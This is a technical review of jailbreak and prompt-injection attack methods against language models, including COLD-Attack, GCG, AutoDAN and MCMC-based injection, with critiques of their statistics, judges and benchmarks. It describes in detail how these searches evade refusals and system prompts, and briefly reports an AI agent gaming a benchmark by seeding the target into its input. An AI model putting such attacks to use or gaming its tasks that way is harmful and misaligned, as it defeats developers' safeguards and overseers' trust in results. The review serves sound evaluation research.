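| 0 | 0.881 | Undefined | 0.774 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.881 | 0.532 | 0.014 |

At c = 10 the steps overshoot so far that the tokens almost always differ. Smaller steps remove the dependence on c but not the error. As α approaches 0, the probability of agreement approaches 0.731 for every c.

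*Structured Voronoi Sampling* aims to fix both problems. The method divides the space into one cell per token, containing the points closer to that token than to any other. It spreads each token's probability over its cell, so a point drawn from the resulting density rounds to each token with the right probability. It moves through the space using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current point as a ball rolling over the energy surface. At the border between two cells, where the energy jumps, the ball either crosses and changes speed or bounces back.

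This works in theory, but giving a cell the right total requires integrating a Gaussian over that cell, which is infeasible in hundreds of dimensions. The implementation therefore assumes the integrals are equal for all cells, though the paper acknowledges they may not be.

Suppose three equally likely tokens lie at −1, 0 and 3 on a line, and each has a unit-variance Gaussian centred on it and cut off at the edges of its cell. Without the correction, the sampler draws the tokens with probabilities of about 0.31, 0.28 and 0.41. The token at 3 is drawn too often because it is further from the others, so its cell boundary cuts off less of its Gaussian. In the two-token case the cells are mirror images, so the method gives the correct 0.881.

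### What a faithful sampler needs

All these methods are forms of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). A Markov chain moves from one text to the next at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current text. For texts of a fixed length, two conditions guarantee that it converges to the target distribution. The chain must be ergodic, meaning that from any starting text it has a chance of being at any other after enough steps. It must also leave the target distribution invariant, meaning that texts that already follow it still do after another step.

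The Metropolis–Hastings rule is the usual way to secure invariance. The sampler proposes a new text x′ with probability q(x′ | x), then accepts it with probability

min{1, [p(x′) q(x | x′)] / [p(x) q(x′ | x)]}.

If the sampler rejects a proposal, it keeps the current text and counts that text again as a sample. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (2023) explains that the unknown normalizing constant Z cancels because the target probabilities appear only as a ratio in the acceptance probability.

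Suppose each proposal in the two-token case flips one token at random. A flip that makes the tokens agree lowers the energy, so the sampler always accepts it. A flip that makes them differ raises the energy by 2, so the sampler accepts it with probability exp(−2), or 0.135. If the tokens agree in 88.1% of texts, then at each step a fraction 0.881 × 0.135 = 0.119 of all texts changes from agreeing to differing, which balances the 0.119 that changes from differing to agreeing, whatever the value of c.

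MuCoLa cannot simply add this rule, because computing q(x′ | x) requires the probability that a noisy step ends anywhere in the cell around x′. Structured Voronoi sampling could not compute this kind of integral either. Du and colleagues found that approximate integration algorithms barely worked beyond 100 dimensions, while the embeddings of models such as GPT-2 have around 1,000.

Their solution is to propose real tokens directly. At each position, their sampler p-NCG chooses a token with probability proportional to

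exp(−½ ∇E · (x′ − x) − |x′ − x| / 2α),

where |x′ − x| adds up the absolute differences between the two embeddings. The first term contains the straight-line estimate that GCG uses for its shortlist. The second makes distant tokens less likely, because the estimate is unreliable far from the current token. One softmax per position gives all the proposal probabilities, so the Metropolis–Hastings rule is easy to apply.

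The accept-or-reject step requires extra computation. For quadratic energies, Du and colleagues prove that the sampler approaches the right distribution without this step as the step size α shrinks, but that the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with 1/α.

p-NCG can change several tokens at once when it starts from random text. Once a sentence has taken shape, it proposes at most one change at a time, and about 15% of its proposals change nothing. The researchers therefore built a second sampler, Gibbs with Langevin, which works on one position at a time and always proposes a different token. A hybrid begins with p-NCG and then switches.

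### Do faithful samplers write better text?

Du and colleagues first tested the methods on a model small enough to solve exactly. It has five tokens in a ring, each −1 or +1, and its energy is lower when neighbours agree. At the interaction strength they chose, the probability that all five tokens agree is about 0.33, compared with 0.06 for random tokens. They measured error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts.

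COLD's relaxed density was far from the target. MuCoLa came fairly close at some step sizes but was not correct at any. The faithful samplers converged, as did structured Voronoi sampling, which benefits from this model's symmetry.

The size of COLD's error in this test is hard to interpret. Du and colleagues define the energy without squared terms, so its relaxed density has an infinite total, as in the two-token case with c = 0. They nevertheless report estimates from a million Gaussian samples, which requires a proper Gaussian, and they don't explain in the paper or its appendix how they obtained one. Adding squared terms would produce one, but the amount added affects the answer. It probably changes the distance they plot, though not the conclusion that COLD samples from the wrong distribution.

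In the next experiment, the samplers drew 20-token texts from GPT-2 without added requirements. The average energy of the faithful samplers' texts soon matched that of text generated normally by GPT-2, while MuCoLa's remained higher. Three further tasks added requirements: a restaurant review about a given type of food, a text with a given sentiment, and a text with fixed words at three positions. A separate classifier judged success on the first two. The third has no success rate because every method keeps the fixed words in place.

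| Method | Food: success | Food: perplexity | Sentiment: success | Sentiment: perplexity | Fixed words: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuCoLa | 58% | 33.1 | 66% | 85.7 | 95.4 |
| Structured Voronoi sampling | 92% | 13.9 | 84% | 32.7 | 77.2 |
| p-NCG | 96% | 6.8 | 92% | 39.0 | 71.5 |
| Hybrid | 99% | 5.2 | 96% | 23.6 | 55.1 |

The hybrid was best in every column. In the sentiment task, its texts were also much more varied, with 97% of their three-token sequences distinct, against 53% for MuCoLa and 41% for structured Voronoi sampling. In the task with fixed words, all three methods produced about equally varied texts.

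These results do not isolate the effect of faithfulness. The new samplers also propose tokens differently, and Du and colleagues did not test them on these tasks without the accept-or-reject step. The older methods' scores on the first two tasks are identical to those in *Structured Voronoi Sampling*, which describes texts of 20 tokens, while Du and colleagues describe texts of 15. They left COLD out of the text experiments. They also acknowledge that a biased sampler could in principle do better, either because it converges faster or because its bias happens to compensate for a flaw in the energy.

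### Sampling or noisy optimisation?

COLD-Attack inherits COLD's relaxation and its decoding by a language model, so the same objections apply. The noise schedule also departs from sampling. If the noise in Langevin dynamics has β times its standard variance, the target becomes proportional to exp(−E/β). In the two-token case, the correct probability of agreement is 0.881 for β = 1, 0.982 for β = 0.5 and 0.9997 for β = 0.25. Reducing the noise in stages, as COLD does, therefore pushes the search towards the texts with the lowest energy. Simulated annealing, an optimisation method, works the same way. Kumar and colleagues also reduce β towards zero, but describe the result as a sample from exp(−E)/Z.

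Guo and colleagues then generate several prompts per request and keep the one that works best, which changes the distribution again. "Noisy optimisation" describes the whole procedure better than "sampling", though this looser use of "sampling" is common. *OpenEBFM* (2026) presents a language model that searches for a low-energy internal state before writing. The paper calls this search MCMC sampling but leaves out the noise because training was more stable without it, so the search is gradient descent from a random starting point.

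An attacker needs only one prompt that works, so it matters little whether the method is truly a sampler. A correct sampler may even be a poor way to find that prompt. Suppose one prompt has an energy of 0 and a million others have an energy of 10. Each of the others is about 22,000 times less likely than the best prompt, but together they have 98% of the probability. A correct sampler would return the best prompt only about once in 46 draws, whereas a good optimiser would find it directly.

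### A Markov chain with a learned energy

*Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule in a prompt injection attack, in which a user's text overrides the developer's instructions to the model. In one task, the injected text is meant to make the model name the wrong capital for an invented country.

Their energy comes from a small classifier instead of a target loss. They ran many handwritten prompts through an open model, recorded its internal activations, and trained the classifier to tell successful prompts from failed ones. The sampler changes one word at a time. BERT proposes a replacement, and the acceptance rule compares the energies of the old and new prompts. *Mix and Match* (2022) introduced this procedure for ordinary controlled writing. The procedure needs no gradients and no access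 to the model under attack, and every intermediate prompt consists of real tokens.

The link between this energy and success is weaker in theory than it looks. If the classifier's logits for failure and success are f₀ and f₁, the energy is

−log(exp f₀ + exp f₁).

Logits of (1, 3) mean that success is likely, and logits of (3, 1) mean that it is unlikely, but both give an energy of −3.13. Adding 5 to both logits lowers the energy by 5 without changing the classifier's prediction. Training depends only on the difference between the logits, so it does not directly teach the classifier to give successful prompts a low energy.

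In practice, lower energy did go with higher success. Li and colleagues grouped their starting prompts by success rate and found a correlation of −0.98 between each group's average energy and its success rate. Group averages hide differences between individual prompts, though, so energy may predict a single prompt's success much less well.

The sampler raised the average attack success rate (ASR) across five models from 44.6% for the starting prompts to 49.6%, as judged by keyword matching or GPT-4o-mini, depending on the task. Much of the gain came from the model whose activations had guided the search. On the other four, the average rose only from 41.3% to 44.1%, and the ASR on GPT-4o-mini did not change. The search helped more on two tasks that were not in the classifier's training data, where the ASR rose from 20.7% to 36.6%.

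The method has the acceptance rule required to sample faithfully from the given distribution, but it returns the lowest-energy prompt the chain visited, so it too uses a sampler as an optimiser.

### When correct samples matter

An ASR measures how often a search finds a prompt that works. To estimate how often a model will fail by accident, a developer would instead need to know how common such prompts are among the things people might ordinarily type. These prompts may be too rare to find by sampling ordinary text, so a researcher could sample from an energy that favours them and then correct for that bias.

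Suppose 1% of ordinary requests for the cooking assistant's leek soup recipe succeed, and the energy makes each of these 100 times as likely relative to the rest. An accurate sampler would then return successful requests about 50% of the time, and dividing their weight by 100 would recover the true figure of 1%. If a biased sampler returned them 80% of the time, the same correction would give 3.8%, almost four times the true figure, and the samples would not reveal the error.

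COLD-Attack's prompts cannot support such an estimate, because nobody knows how likely the whole procedure is to produce each one. Samples from a method like p-NCG could in principle support one, but only for texts of a fixed length and only after enough steps. It is hard to judge how many steps are enough, because a chain can appear to have converged when it has reached only one family of successful prompts and not yet another.

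## How well can fluency, wording and placement be controlled?

Guo and colleagues tested COLD-Attack in 2024 in all three settings: continuing a request, paraphrasing it, and filling the gap between it and a fixed instruction. They chose 50 of AdvBench's 520 requests to cover many topics with little repetition. The main targets were Vicuna, Guanaco, Mistral and Llama 2, all open chat models with about seven billion parameters. These are small models from 2023, so the results reflect the safety training of that time.

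Two judges scored the replies. The first checks for refusal phrases. The second, GPT-4, classifies each reply as harmful or not, given the request. Guo and colleagues trust GPT-4 more because its verdicts agreed better with human ones, although they give no figures for this.

### Fluent continuations

These are the results for Llama 2 when the search added text after the request.

| Method | ASR, phrase matching | ASR, GPT-4 | Perplexity |
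|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 4% | 4% | – |
| GCG | 90% | 68% | 5,740 |
| GCG with perplexity penalty | 82% | 28% | 1,142 |
| AutoDAN-Zhu | 92% | 68% | 152 |
| COLD-Attack | 92% | 66% | 25 |

COLD-Attack succeeded about as often as GCG and AutoDAN-Zhu, and its wording was far more ordinary. The perplexity of its prompts stayed between 25 and 33 on all four models. Perplexity was always measured with Vicuna-7B, so the low scores on the other three models did not depend on scoring prompts with the model under attack. However, giving fluency more weight in the energy lowered the success rate on Llama 2.

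Low perplexity does not guarantee finished sentences. The search generates a fixed number of tokens, and several continuations printed in the paper stop mid-sentence. BERT also classified 88% to 98% of the continuations as plausible next sentences, but a text might pass that check just by staying on topic.

The success rates should also be compared with a no-attack baseline. Without an attack, Vicuna complied with 48% of the requests as measured by phrase matching, or 30% as judged by GPT-4. A phrase-matching score of 100% on Vicuna is therefore a gain of 52 points, whereas on Llama 2 almost all of the success came from the attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn that a high baseline may mean that some test requests are not really harmful. A suffix can even reduce compliance. By phrase matching, PEZ and GBDA scored 28% and 20% on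 Vicuna, compared with 48% for the requests alone.

GCG scored 100% by phrase matching on Vicuna, Guanaco and Mistral, partly because the researchers stopped each search as soon as the reply contained none of the listed refusal phrases, which is the same test phrase matching uses. On Mistral, only 42% of GCG's results were successful under GPT-4 evaluation, compared with 90% of COLD-Attack's. Early stopping may have contributed to that gap, because a longer search might have found prompts that also passed the GPT-4 evaluation.

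### What 50 requests can separate

On Llama 2, GPT-4 accepted 34 replies for GCG and 33 for COLD-Attack, so their scores of 68% and 66% differ by one request. The usual 95% margin of error for a success rate p measured on n requests is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a 66% success rate on 50 requests, this margin is about 13 points in either direction. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that even this is too narrow for small tests. In its simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula also wrongly gives a margin of zero at a score of 100%. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 52% to 78% for 33 successes out of 50, and from 93% to 100% for 50 out of 50.

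All the methods were tested on the same requests, so comparing them request by request could be more precise. The totals are not enough for that comparison, because the results of GCG and COLD-Attack could differ on as few as one request or as many as 33. Larger gaps are safer to interpret, such as the 38 points between COLD-Attack and GCG with a perplexity penalty, which is about twice the margin of error for such a difference.

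Guo and colleagues also ran COLD-Attack on all 520 AdvBench requests. GPT-4 judged 67% of the attacks successful on Llama 2 and 90% to 93% on the other models. The margin of error for Llama 2 falls to about 4 points, but this is somewhat too small because AdvBench's requests are highly repetitive, as Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. The larger test gives a better estimate for COLD-Attack, but no other method was run on all 520 requests.

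The methods also had different numbers of attempts. COLD-Attack and AutoDAN-Zhu each produced eight prompts per request, and the researchers selected one result, while GCG produced a single prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that a best-of-many score and a single-attempt score measure different things. If every prompt had an independent 13% chance of working, at least one of eight would work with probability

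1 − 0.87⁸ = 0.67.

Prompts for the same request are unlikely to be independent, so COLD-Attack's single-prompt rate was probably higher than 13%, but the published figures are not enough to calculate it.

Extra attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If GPT-4 wrongly accepted 5% of failed replies, it would accept at least one of eight failures 34% of the time. GPT-4 both selected and judged COLD-Attack's replies, so it could make the same error at both steps.

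How often GPT-4 makes such errors depends on the replies and its instructions. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a GPT-4 judge agreed with human labels on 81% of replies in one comparison and 85% in another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that four other automatic judges were barely better than chance at matching human labels on replies to attacks. That test was unusually hard because it included only replies that a separate judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals.

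Phrase matching is even less reliable. *PandaGuard* (2025) found that it consistently gives higher success rates than language-model judges. Its agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.07 to 0.13, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

A judge's errors can also make one method look better than another. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 60% of requests, and the judge correctly labels 90% of those successes. If it mislabels 10% of the first attack's failures as successes, but 25% of the second's, the measured success rates will be 58% and 64%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that unreadable suffixes may cause such errors, because they may lead models to give confused replies that look harmful.

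### Does a paraphrase still make the same request?

Guo and colleagues compared COLD-Attack's paraphrases with ordinary rewrites by GPT-4, again using GPT-4 as the judge.

| Prompt | Vicuna | Guanaco | Mistral | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 30% | 26% | 4% | 4% |
| GPT-4's rewrite | 22% | 24% | 6% | 4% |
| COLD-Attack's rewrite | 80% | 78% | 90% | 74% |

Two other paraphrasing methods scored between 2% and 36%. Rewording alone therefore had little effect, and the gains came from optimising the rewrite against the model. But none of the other methods was designed to change the model's behaviour, so the table does not compare COLD-Attack with other attacks.

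The gains matter less if the search succeeds by drifting towards a request that the model was never trained to refuse. Guo and colleagues measured how close the rewrites stayed to the originals using BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which compares words in context. COLD-Attack's rewrites had BLEU scores of 0.41 to 0.60 and BERTScores of 0.71 to 0.74, compared with 0.37 and 0.75 for GPT-4's.

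The paper treats a higher BLEU score as better, although an unchanged copy of the request would score highest. *Paraphrase Generation as Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation* (2020), which introduced one of the rival paraphrasing methods, instead uses the BLEU score between input and output to measure how much the wording has changed. A toy example, with "Give me a recipe for leek soup" as the original, shows how little shared words reveal about the request.

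| Rewrite | Same request? | Words shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Give me a history of leek soup | No | 5 of 7 |
| Tell me how to cook soup from leeks | Yes | 2 of 8 |

*On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared BLEU and BERTScore with human ratings of English paraphrases. The correlation with human ratings was −0.11 for BLEU and 0.49 for BERTScore. For pairs of rewrites that changed the wording about equally but differed in meaning, it rose to only 0.07 for BLEU but to 0.79 for BERTScore.

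BERTScore is therefore the better evidence, but its raw values are hard to interpret. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), who introduced it in *BERTScore*, found that scores tend to fall in a narrow range. They suggest rescaling them with the average score b of unrelated sentence pairs:

(score − b)/(1 − b).

If similarity is rescaled so that unrelated pairs score 0 and identical pairs score 1, a score of 0.72 becomes 0.30 if unrelated pairs originally averaged 0.6, but 0.65 if they averaged 0.2. Guo and colleagues don't report this baseline. Their comparison with GPT-4 is more helpful, since it suggests that COLD-Attack's rewrites preserved meaning nearly as well as GPT-4's on average. But a minority of rewrites could have changed the request without lowering the average much, and those may be the ones that worked. Separate scores for successful and failed rewrites would help show whether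 this happened.

The search itself uses a cruder measure of meaning, the similarity of averaged token embeddings, which ignores word order. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains sentence pairs that expose this weakness, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Models that could not use the wider context failed to tell such pairs apart even after training on them.

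The printed examples include close paraphrases and a clear case of drift in meaning. In one rewrite that had to include emotional keywords, those words became part of the name of the thing requested, which turned it into something imaginary, and the model replied with what it described as fiction. Similarly, if a request for leek soup became one for "joyful moon soup", a cooking assistant might make up a recipe without revealing the one its developer wanted to withhold.

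GPT-4, as the judge, is instructed to check whether the reply promotes harm or gives dangerous instructions, so it might pass a harmful answer to a different request. A more reliable test would have people check whether the rewritten prompt makes the same request as the original and whether the reply answers that request.

### Setting the tone with keywords

To control a paraphrase's tone, Guo and colleagues added an energy term that rewards positive or negative words. The table shows how often the prompts met the tone requirement and how often GPT-4 judged the attack successful.

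| Model | ASR, no tone required | Positive tone met | ASR, positive | Negative tone met | ASR, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 80% | 100% | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| Guanaco | 78% | 70% | 56% | 96% | 80% |
| Mistral | 90% | 94% | 60% | 100% | 90% |
| Llama 2 | 74% | 96% | 58% | 76% | 40% |

The extra requirement usually made the attack less successful. Requiring a positive tone lowered the success rate by 16 to 30 points. Requiring a negative tone lowered it by 34 points on Llama 2 but did not lower it on Guanaco or Mistral.

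Guo and colleagues conclude that models differ in their susceptibility to emotional wording. Negative prompts did better by 30 points on Mistral and 24 on Guanaco, which is more than chance would easily explain. (The paper's text gives 14 points for Guanaco, but its table gives 24.) On Llama 2, positive prompts did better by 18 points, just inside the margin of error for two separate samples of 50. In another test, the researchers instructed Llama 2 to reply in either an excited or a sad way, and the excited version again did better, by 80% to 64% on phrase matching.

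Emotion may not be the cause, though, because the two keyword lists contain different words, and some words fit into a request more easily than others. Testing several lists for each tone would help separate the effect of emotion from that of particular words.

A sentence can also contain a cheerful word and still be sad, as in "The joyful days of leek soup are over". In one printed example, the search met the positive requirement partly by calling a person in the request "excited", which hardly changes the request's overall tone. The method clearly controls vocabulary, but the evidence that it controls tone is weaker.

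Attack success and tone also appear in separate columns, although the stated goal is to satisfy every constraint at once. On Llama 2, 76% of the negative prompts met the tone requirement and 40% succeeded as attacks, so anywhere from 16% to 40% could have done both.

### Placing text before a fixed ending

In the insertion setting, the fixed instruction after the generated passage specified an emotional tone, certain keywords, a file format or the style of a social media post. The table gives the range of results across these four instructions on Llama 2.

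| Method | ASR, GPT-4 | Reply follows the instruction | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and instruction only | 6–24% | 10–24% | – |
| GCG | 42–52% | 24–44% | 1,831–2,685 |
| AutoDAN-Zhu | 66–74% | 44–52% | 113–177 |
| COLD-Attack | 80–88% | 64–72% | 58–68 |

COLD-Attack did best on every instruction by all three measures. However, some of the gaps are within the margin of error, and the four tests are not independent because they reused the same 50 requests. AutoDAN-Zhu was ahead on three of the four instructions when success was measured by phrase matching. That method may have undercounted COLD-Attack's successes here, because the phrases it counts as failures include harmless openings such as "Hello!", which a lively post might well contain.

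The third column measures control over the reply. That control comes from an ordinary instruction that anyone could add to a prompt. A classifier checked the tone of the replies, and people checked format and style. Only perplexity gives any evidence of whether the inserted passage leads naturally into the instruction, and COLD-Attack's perplexity was about twice as high here as for its continuations.

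The examples suggest that the transition from the passage to the instruction is often rough. In two of the four that the paper prints, the passage breaks off in mid-sentence before the instruction begins. A harmless equivalent would be "Leeks are best in winter, so it is worth Write the recipe as a poem." The fixed length probably contributes, since no term in the energy requires the last sentence to be complete. Placement control therefore kept the attack effective in a fixed position, and more fluent than the alternatives, but did not reliably produce a smooth transition.

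### Variety and speed

Guo and colleagues also measured how much the prompts varied. One score divides the number of distinct word sequences in a set of texts by the total number of sequences. For example, "leek soup leek soup leek pie" has five two-word sequences, of which three are distinct, giving 0.6. COLD-Attack scored 0.79 to 0.96, compared with 0.43 to 0.58 for AutoDAN-Zhu. AutoDAN-Liu, which starts from handwritten prompts, scored 0.12 on Vicuna and 0.16 on Guanaco, but 0.79 on Llama 2.

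Another score, self-BLEU, measures how similar the prompts are in wording. It was 0.29 to 0.48 for COLD-Attack and 1.00 for AutoDAN-Zhu on every model. A low score doesn't establish that the prompts exploit different weaknesses, and random strings would also score low.

COLD-Attack took 15 to 28 minutes per request on one GPU, compared with 157 to 235 minutes for GCG and about 350 for AutoDAN-Zhu. AutoDAN-Liu was about as fast as COLD-Attack. GCG's times appear to be for its full number of steps, although it usually stopped sooner on three of the four models. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG can achieve substantial success with far fewer steps than it usually runs, and they recommend comparing methods at equal compute or equal success. A fair comparison might therefore reduce COLD-Attack's large speed advantage.

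COLD-Attack did better than both AutoDAN methods on models with 13 billion parameters. On Llama 2, for example, GPT-4 classified 52% of COLD-Attack's attacks as successful, compared with 46% for AutoDAN-Liu and 36% for AutoDAN-Zhu. However, AutoDAN-Liu matched or beat COLD-Attack on three of the smaller models by the same measure. The paper's comparison with black-box attacks is less informative because it takes the scores for two of the three rival methods from another study.

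### System prompts and the case for combining methods

The main experiments left out the system prompt, the developer's standing instruction to the model, usually to be helpful and safe. After the conference accepted the paper, users of the published code pointed out that the omission might matter, so Guo and colleagues repeated the continuation test with system prompts.

| Model | ASR, phrase matching: without → with | ASR, GPT-4: without → with |
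|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100% → 82% | 86% → 88% |
| Mistral | 92% → 98% | 90% → 64% |
| Llama 2 | 92% → 70% | 66% → 38% |

As judged by GPT-4, a few sentences of instruction reduced successful attacks by more than a quarter on Mistral and by more than two-fifths on Llama 2. On Mistral, the success rate rose when measured by phrase matching but fell when judged by GPT-4, so the direction of the effect depends on the judge. AutoDAN-Zhu had lower success rates than COLD-Attack when judged by GPT-4, at 18% on Llama 2 and 20% on Mistral.

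Guo and colleagues suspect that COLD-Attack does not lower the target loss enough because it must also satisfy other requirements. GCG brought its loss close to zero even with a system prompt, whereas COLD-Attack's loss stayed well above zero even without one. COLD-Attack still often succeeded at these higher losses, but less often when a system prompt made the model harder to attack.

COLD-Attack feeds its logits to the model through a softmax with a temperature so low that each mixture of tokens is almost a single token. Guo and colleagues note that a higher temperature would reduce the loss of the mixtures but widen the discretisation gap, so the final text might be no better. They suggest a decoding step more like GCG's, which would measure the loss on real tokens.

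The COLD-Attack paper presents its method as a complement to GCG and the AutoDAN methods, not a replacement. A researcher testing a model can use GCG to find out more directly how low the target loss can go, and COLD-Attack to look for failures among prompts with ordinary wording or particular keywords.

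## How do the approaches compare in tests run by others?

When an attack wins a comparison, its developers usually ran the test. They know their own method's settings best, and they choose the requests, the judge and the number of steps. Researchers with no stake in the older methods can test them more evenly, and their rankings sometimes differ greatly from the developers' rankings.

### Random targets at equal compute

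*Claudini* (2026) compares 33 attack methods on a harmless task, chosen to measure how well each method optimises, apart from any trick that helps only with jailbreaks. The researchers drew ten tokens at random from a model's vocabulary, and each method had to find fifteen tokens that would make the model output those ten. The model received no request or other context. Getting the model to agree or change the subject does not help with a random target, so a method can succeed only by lowering the loss.

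Every method had the same budget of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The researchers counted two operations per parameter for each token in a forward pass, and four more in a backward pass. A forward pass over 25 tokens takes a model with 7 billion parameters about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations. The budget allows about 285,000 forward passes, or about 95,000 pairs of forward and backward passes.

The table shows the average loss on five open models for some of the methods. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability that a model gave to a target token.

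| Method | Average loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best methods designed by AI agents | 1.85 | 1 in 6 |
| TAO-Attack | 3.26 | 1 in 26 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 1 in 84 |
| PGD | 4.44 | 1 in 85 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 1 in 87 |
| GBDA | 11.01 | 1 in 60,000 |
| PEZ | 11.21 | 1 in 74,000 |
| *Uniform guess* | *11.8* | *1 in 130,000* |
| BEAST | 13.58 | 1 in 790,000 |
| Regularised relaxation | 16.48 | 1 in 14 million |
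| COLD-Attack | 17.77 | 1 in 52 million |

The paper's formula sums the loss over the ten target tokens, but the figures make sense only as averages per token. If 17.77 were a sum, even the last-place method would have given each random token a probability of about 17%.

A model that gave every token equal probability would have a loss per token equal to the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size. That is 10.4 for Llama 2 (32,000 tokens) and 12.5 for the Gemma models (about 256,000 tokens). This uniform loss averages about 11.8 across the five models. A real model can have a higher loss on random tokens because it gives most of the probability to plausible text.

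GCG, PGD and ADC are effectively tied. Their average losses differ by 0.04, while the loss for a single method typically varied by one or two from target to target. Continuous relaxation is neither an advantage nor a handicap in itself, since some relaxed methods match GCG and others are at the bottom of the table. PGD and ADC probably match it because they push each mixture towards a single token during the search, which keeps the discretisation gap small. In its developers' tests, PGD could match GCG with a tenth of the compute. It doesn't show that advantage here, although it might still lead with a smaller compute budget.

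Regularised relaxation, which penalises free vectors for their distance from the average embedding, had the biggest reversal. It beat GCG on all five models in its developers' tests but came second to last here. The tasks differ, and the method may depend heavily on the step sizes its developers chose for each model.

### Why did COLD-Attack come last?

*Claudini* tested COLD-Attack without its fluency term or the term that discourages refusal phrases, keeping only the target loss and the Langevin dynamics. The test therefore measures raw optimisation, not how well COLD-Attack writes readable prompts, which is the purpose of the method. *Claudini* warns that a method may rank poorly because it relies on components that the benchmark leaves out.

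COLD-Attack's loss was higher than that of a uniform guess on every model. It also did worse than a simple baseline that changes the text at random and keeps a change only if the loss falls. Guo and colleagues had suspected that their method fails to lower the target loss enough because it must also satisfy other requirements. This test had no other requirements, so competing requirements cannot be the whole explanation.

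The way COLD-Attack produces its text may also have hurt its results. Unlike PGD, it does not check the loss of real text during the search. It is unclear from the notes on the adaptation whether the language model still shortlisted tokens during decoding. If it did, COLD-Attack had to produce plausible text, while the other methods could use any tokens.

### What AI agents made from the same parts

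*Claudini* mainly examines whether AI agents can design better search algorithms. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of the existing methods. For about a hundred rounds, the agent wrote a new algorithm, tested it and studied the result. Its best algorithms build on ADC, with changes borrowed mostly from other published methods. The researchers saw no fundamentally new idea in them.

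The next table compares one of the two best algorithms with the older methods on each model. The agent had used the first three models during development but not the last two.

| Model | GCG | PGD | ADC | Agent's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.62 | 7.12 | 8.62 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.15 | 3.54 | 6.63 | 4.49 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.04 | 6.04 | 4.25 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.78 | 1.88 | 0.27 | 1.41 |
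| Llama 3 8B | 3.55 | 3.64 | 2.57 | 0.77 |

The results behind the average of 1.85 differ widely between models. The agent's algorithm was far ahead on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, slightly worse than GCG on Llama 2, and worse than plain ADC on Gemma 2. PGD had the lowest loss of the four methods on Llama 2, although it did much worse than GCG on that model in a jailbreak test by its own developers.

The researchers also automatically tuned the settings of 25 of the older methods on Qwen 2.5. GCG's average loss on the five models fell from 4.43 to 3.26. ADC's loss fell from 8.62 to 5.24 on Qwen 2.5 but rose from 6.63 to 10.89 on Llama 2, and its overall average got worse. Default settings can therefore understate how well a method works, but tuning a method on a single model can worsen its results on others.

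Another agent, GPT-5.5, took a shortcut by starting the search from an input that already contained the target, which was possible because the input had room for fifteen tokens and the target had only ten. The loss on new targets for Qwen 2.5 fell to 0.04. The researchers excluded this solution from the main comparison because it is not a better optimiser, but it proves that inputs with very low loss exist. GCG's loss was 7.62 on the same model because it failed to find them.

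The researchers also tested whether success with random targets carries over to another task. They used the agents' algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions planted in the data it reads. The aim was to make the model output one fixed word instead of answering a harmless request. The best algorithms succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best older method after tuning. This task also has a fixed target, and the attack succeeds if the model produces it, which is not enough in a jailbreak.

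### One limit on fluency for every attack

HarmBench, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues released in 2024, was an earlier attempt to standardize jailbreak evaluation. It supplies a set of requests and a judge, a version of Llama 2 13B trained to detect whether a reply carries out the request. Many later papers use the requests, the judge or both.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, describe HarmBench as the most comprehensive benchmark in the number of models and attacks it covers. They argue that comparing success rates alone, as existing benchmarks do, is unfair because attacks differ greatly in fluency and in the computation they require. Their threat model, which defines what an attacker is allowed to do, requires every attack to meet the same fluency limit, leaves a safety-focused system prompt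 in place and counts the operations each attack uses.

They measure fluency by counting pairs of neighbouring tokens in a collection of a trillion tokens of text. The probability of a token depends only on the one before it:

P(w | v) = (times w follows v) / (times v occurs).

Suppose "leek" follows "hot" 1% of the time and "soup" follows "leek" 40% of the time. The perplexity of "hot leek soup" is the square root of 1/(0.01 × 0.4), or about 16. If "leek" followed "hot" only one time in a million, the perplexity would be about 1,600. The filter applies this calculation to every stretch of eight tokens, with a limit that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. Because the score comes from simple counts, it is the same whichever model is under attack, and anyone can see which pair of tokens raised it.

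Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open models, using 300 requests and the judge from HarmBench. The attacks were GCG, BEAST, AutoDAN-Liu, PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request, and PRS, which uses random search to optimise a suffix inside a handwritten template. They first ran each attack unmodified and without the filter, then adapted it to pass the filter.

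| Attack | Average ASR, no filter | Average ASR, adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN-Liu | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

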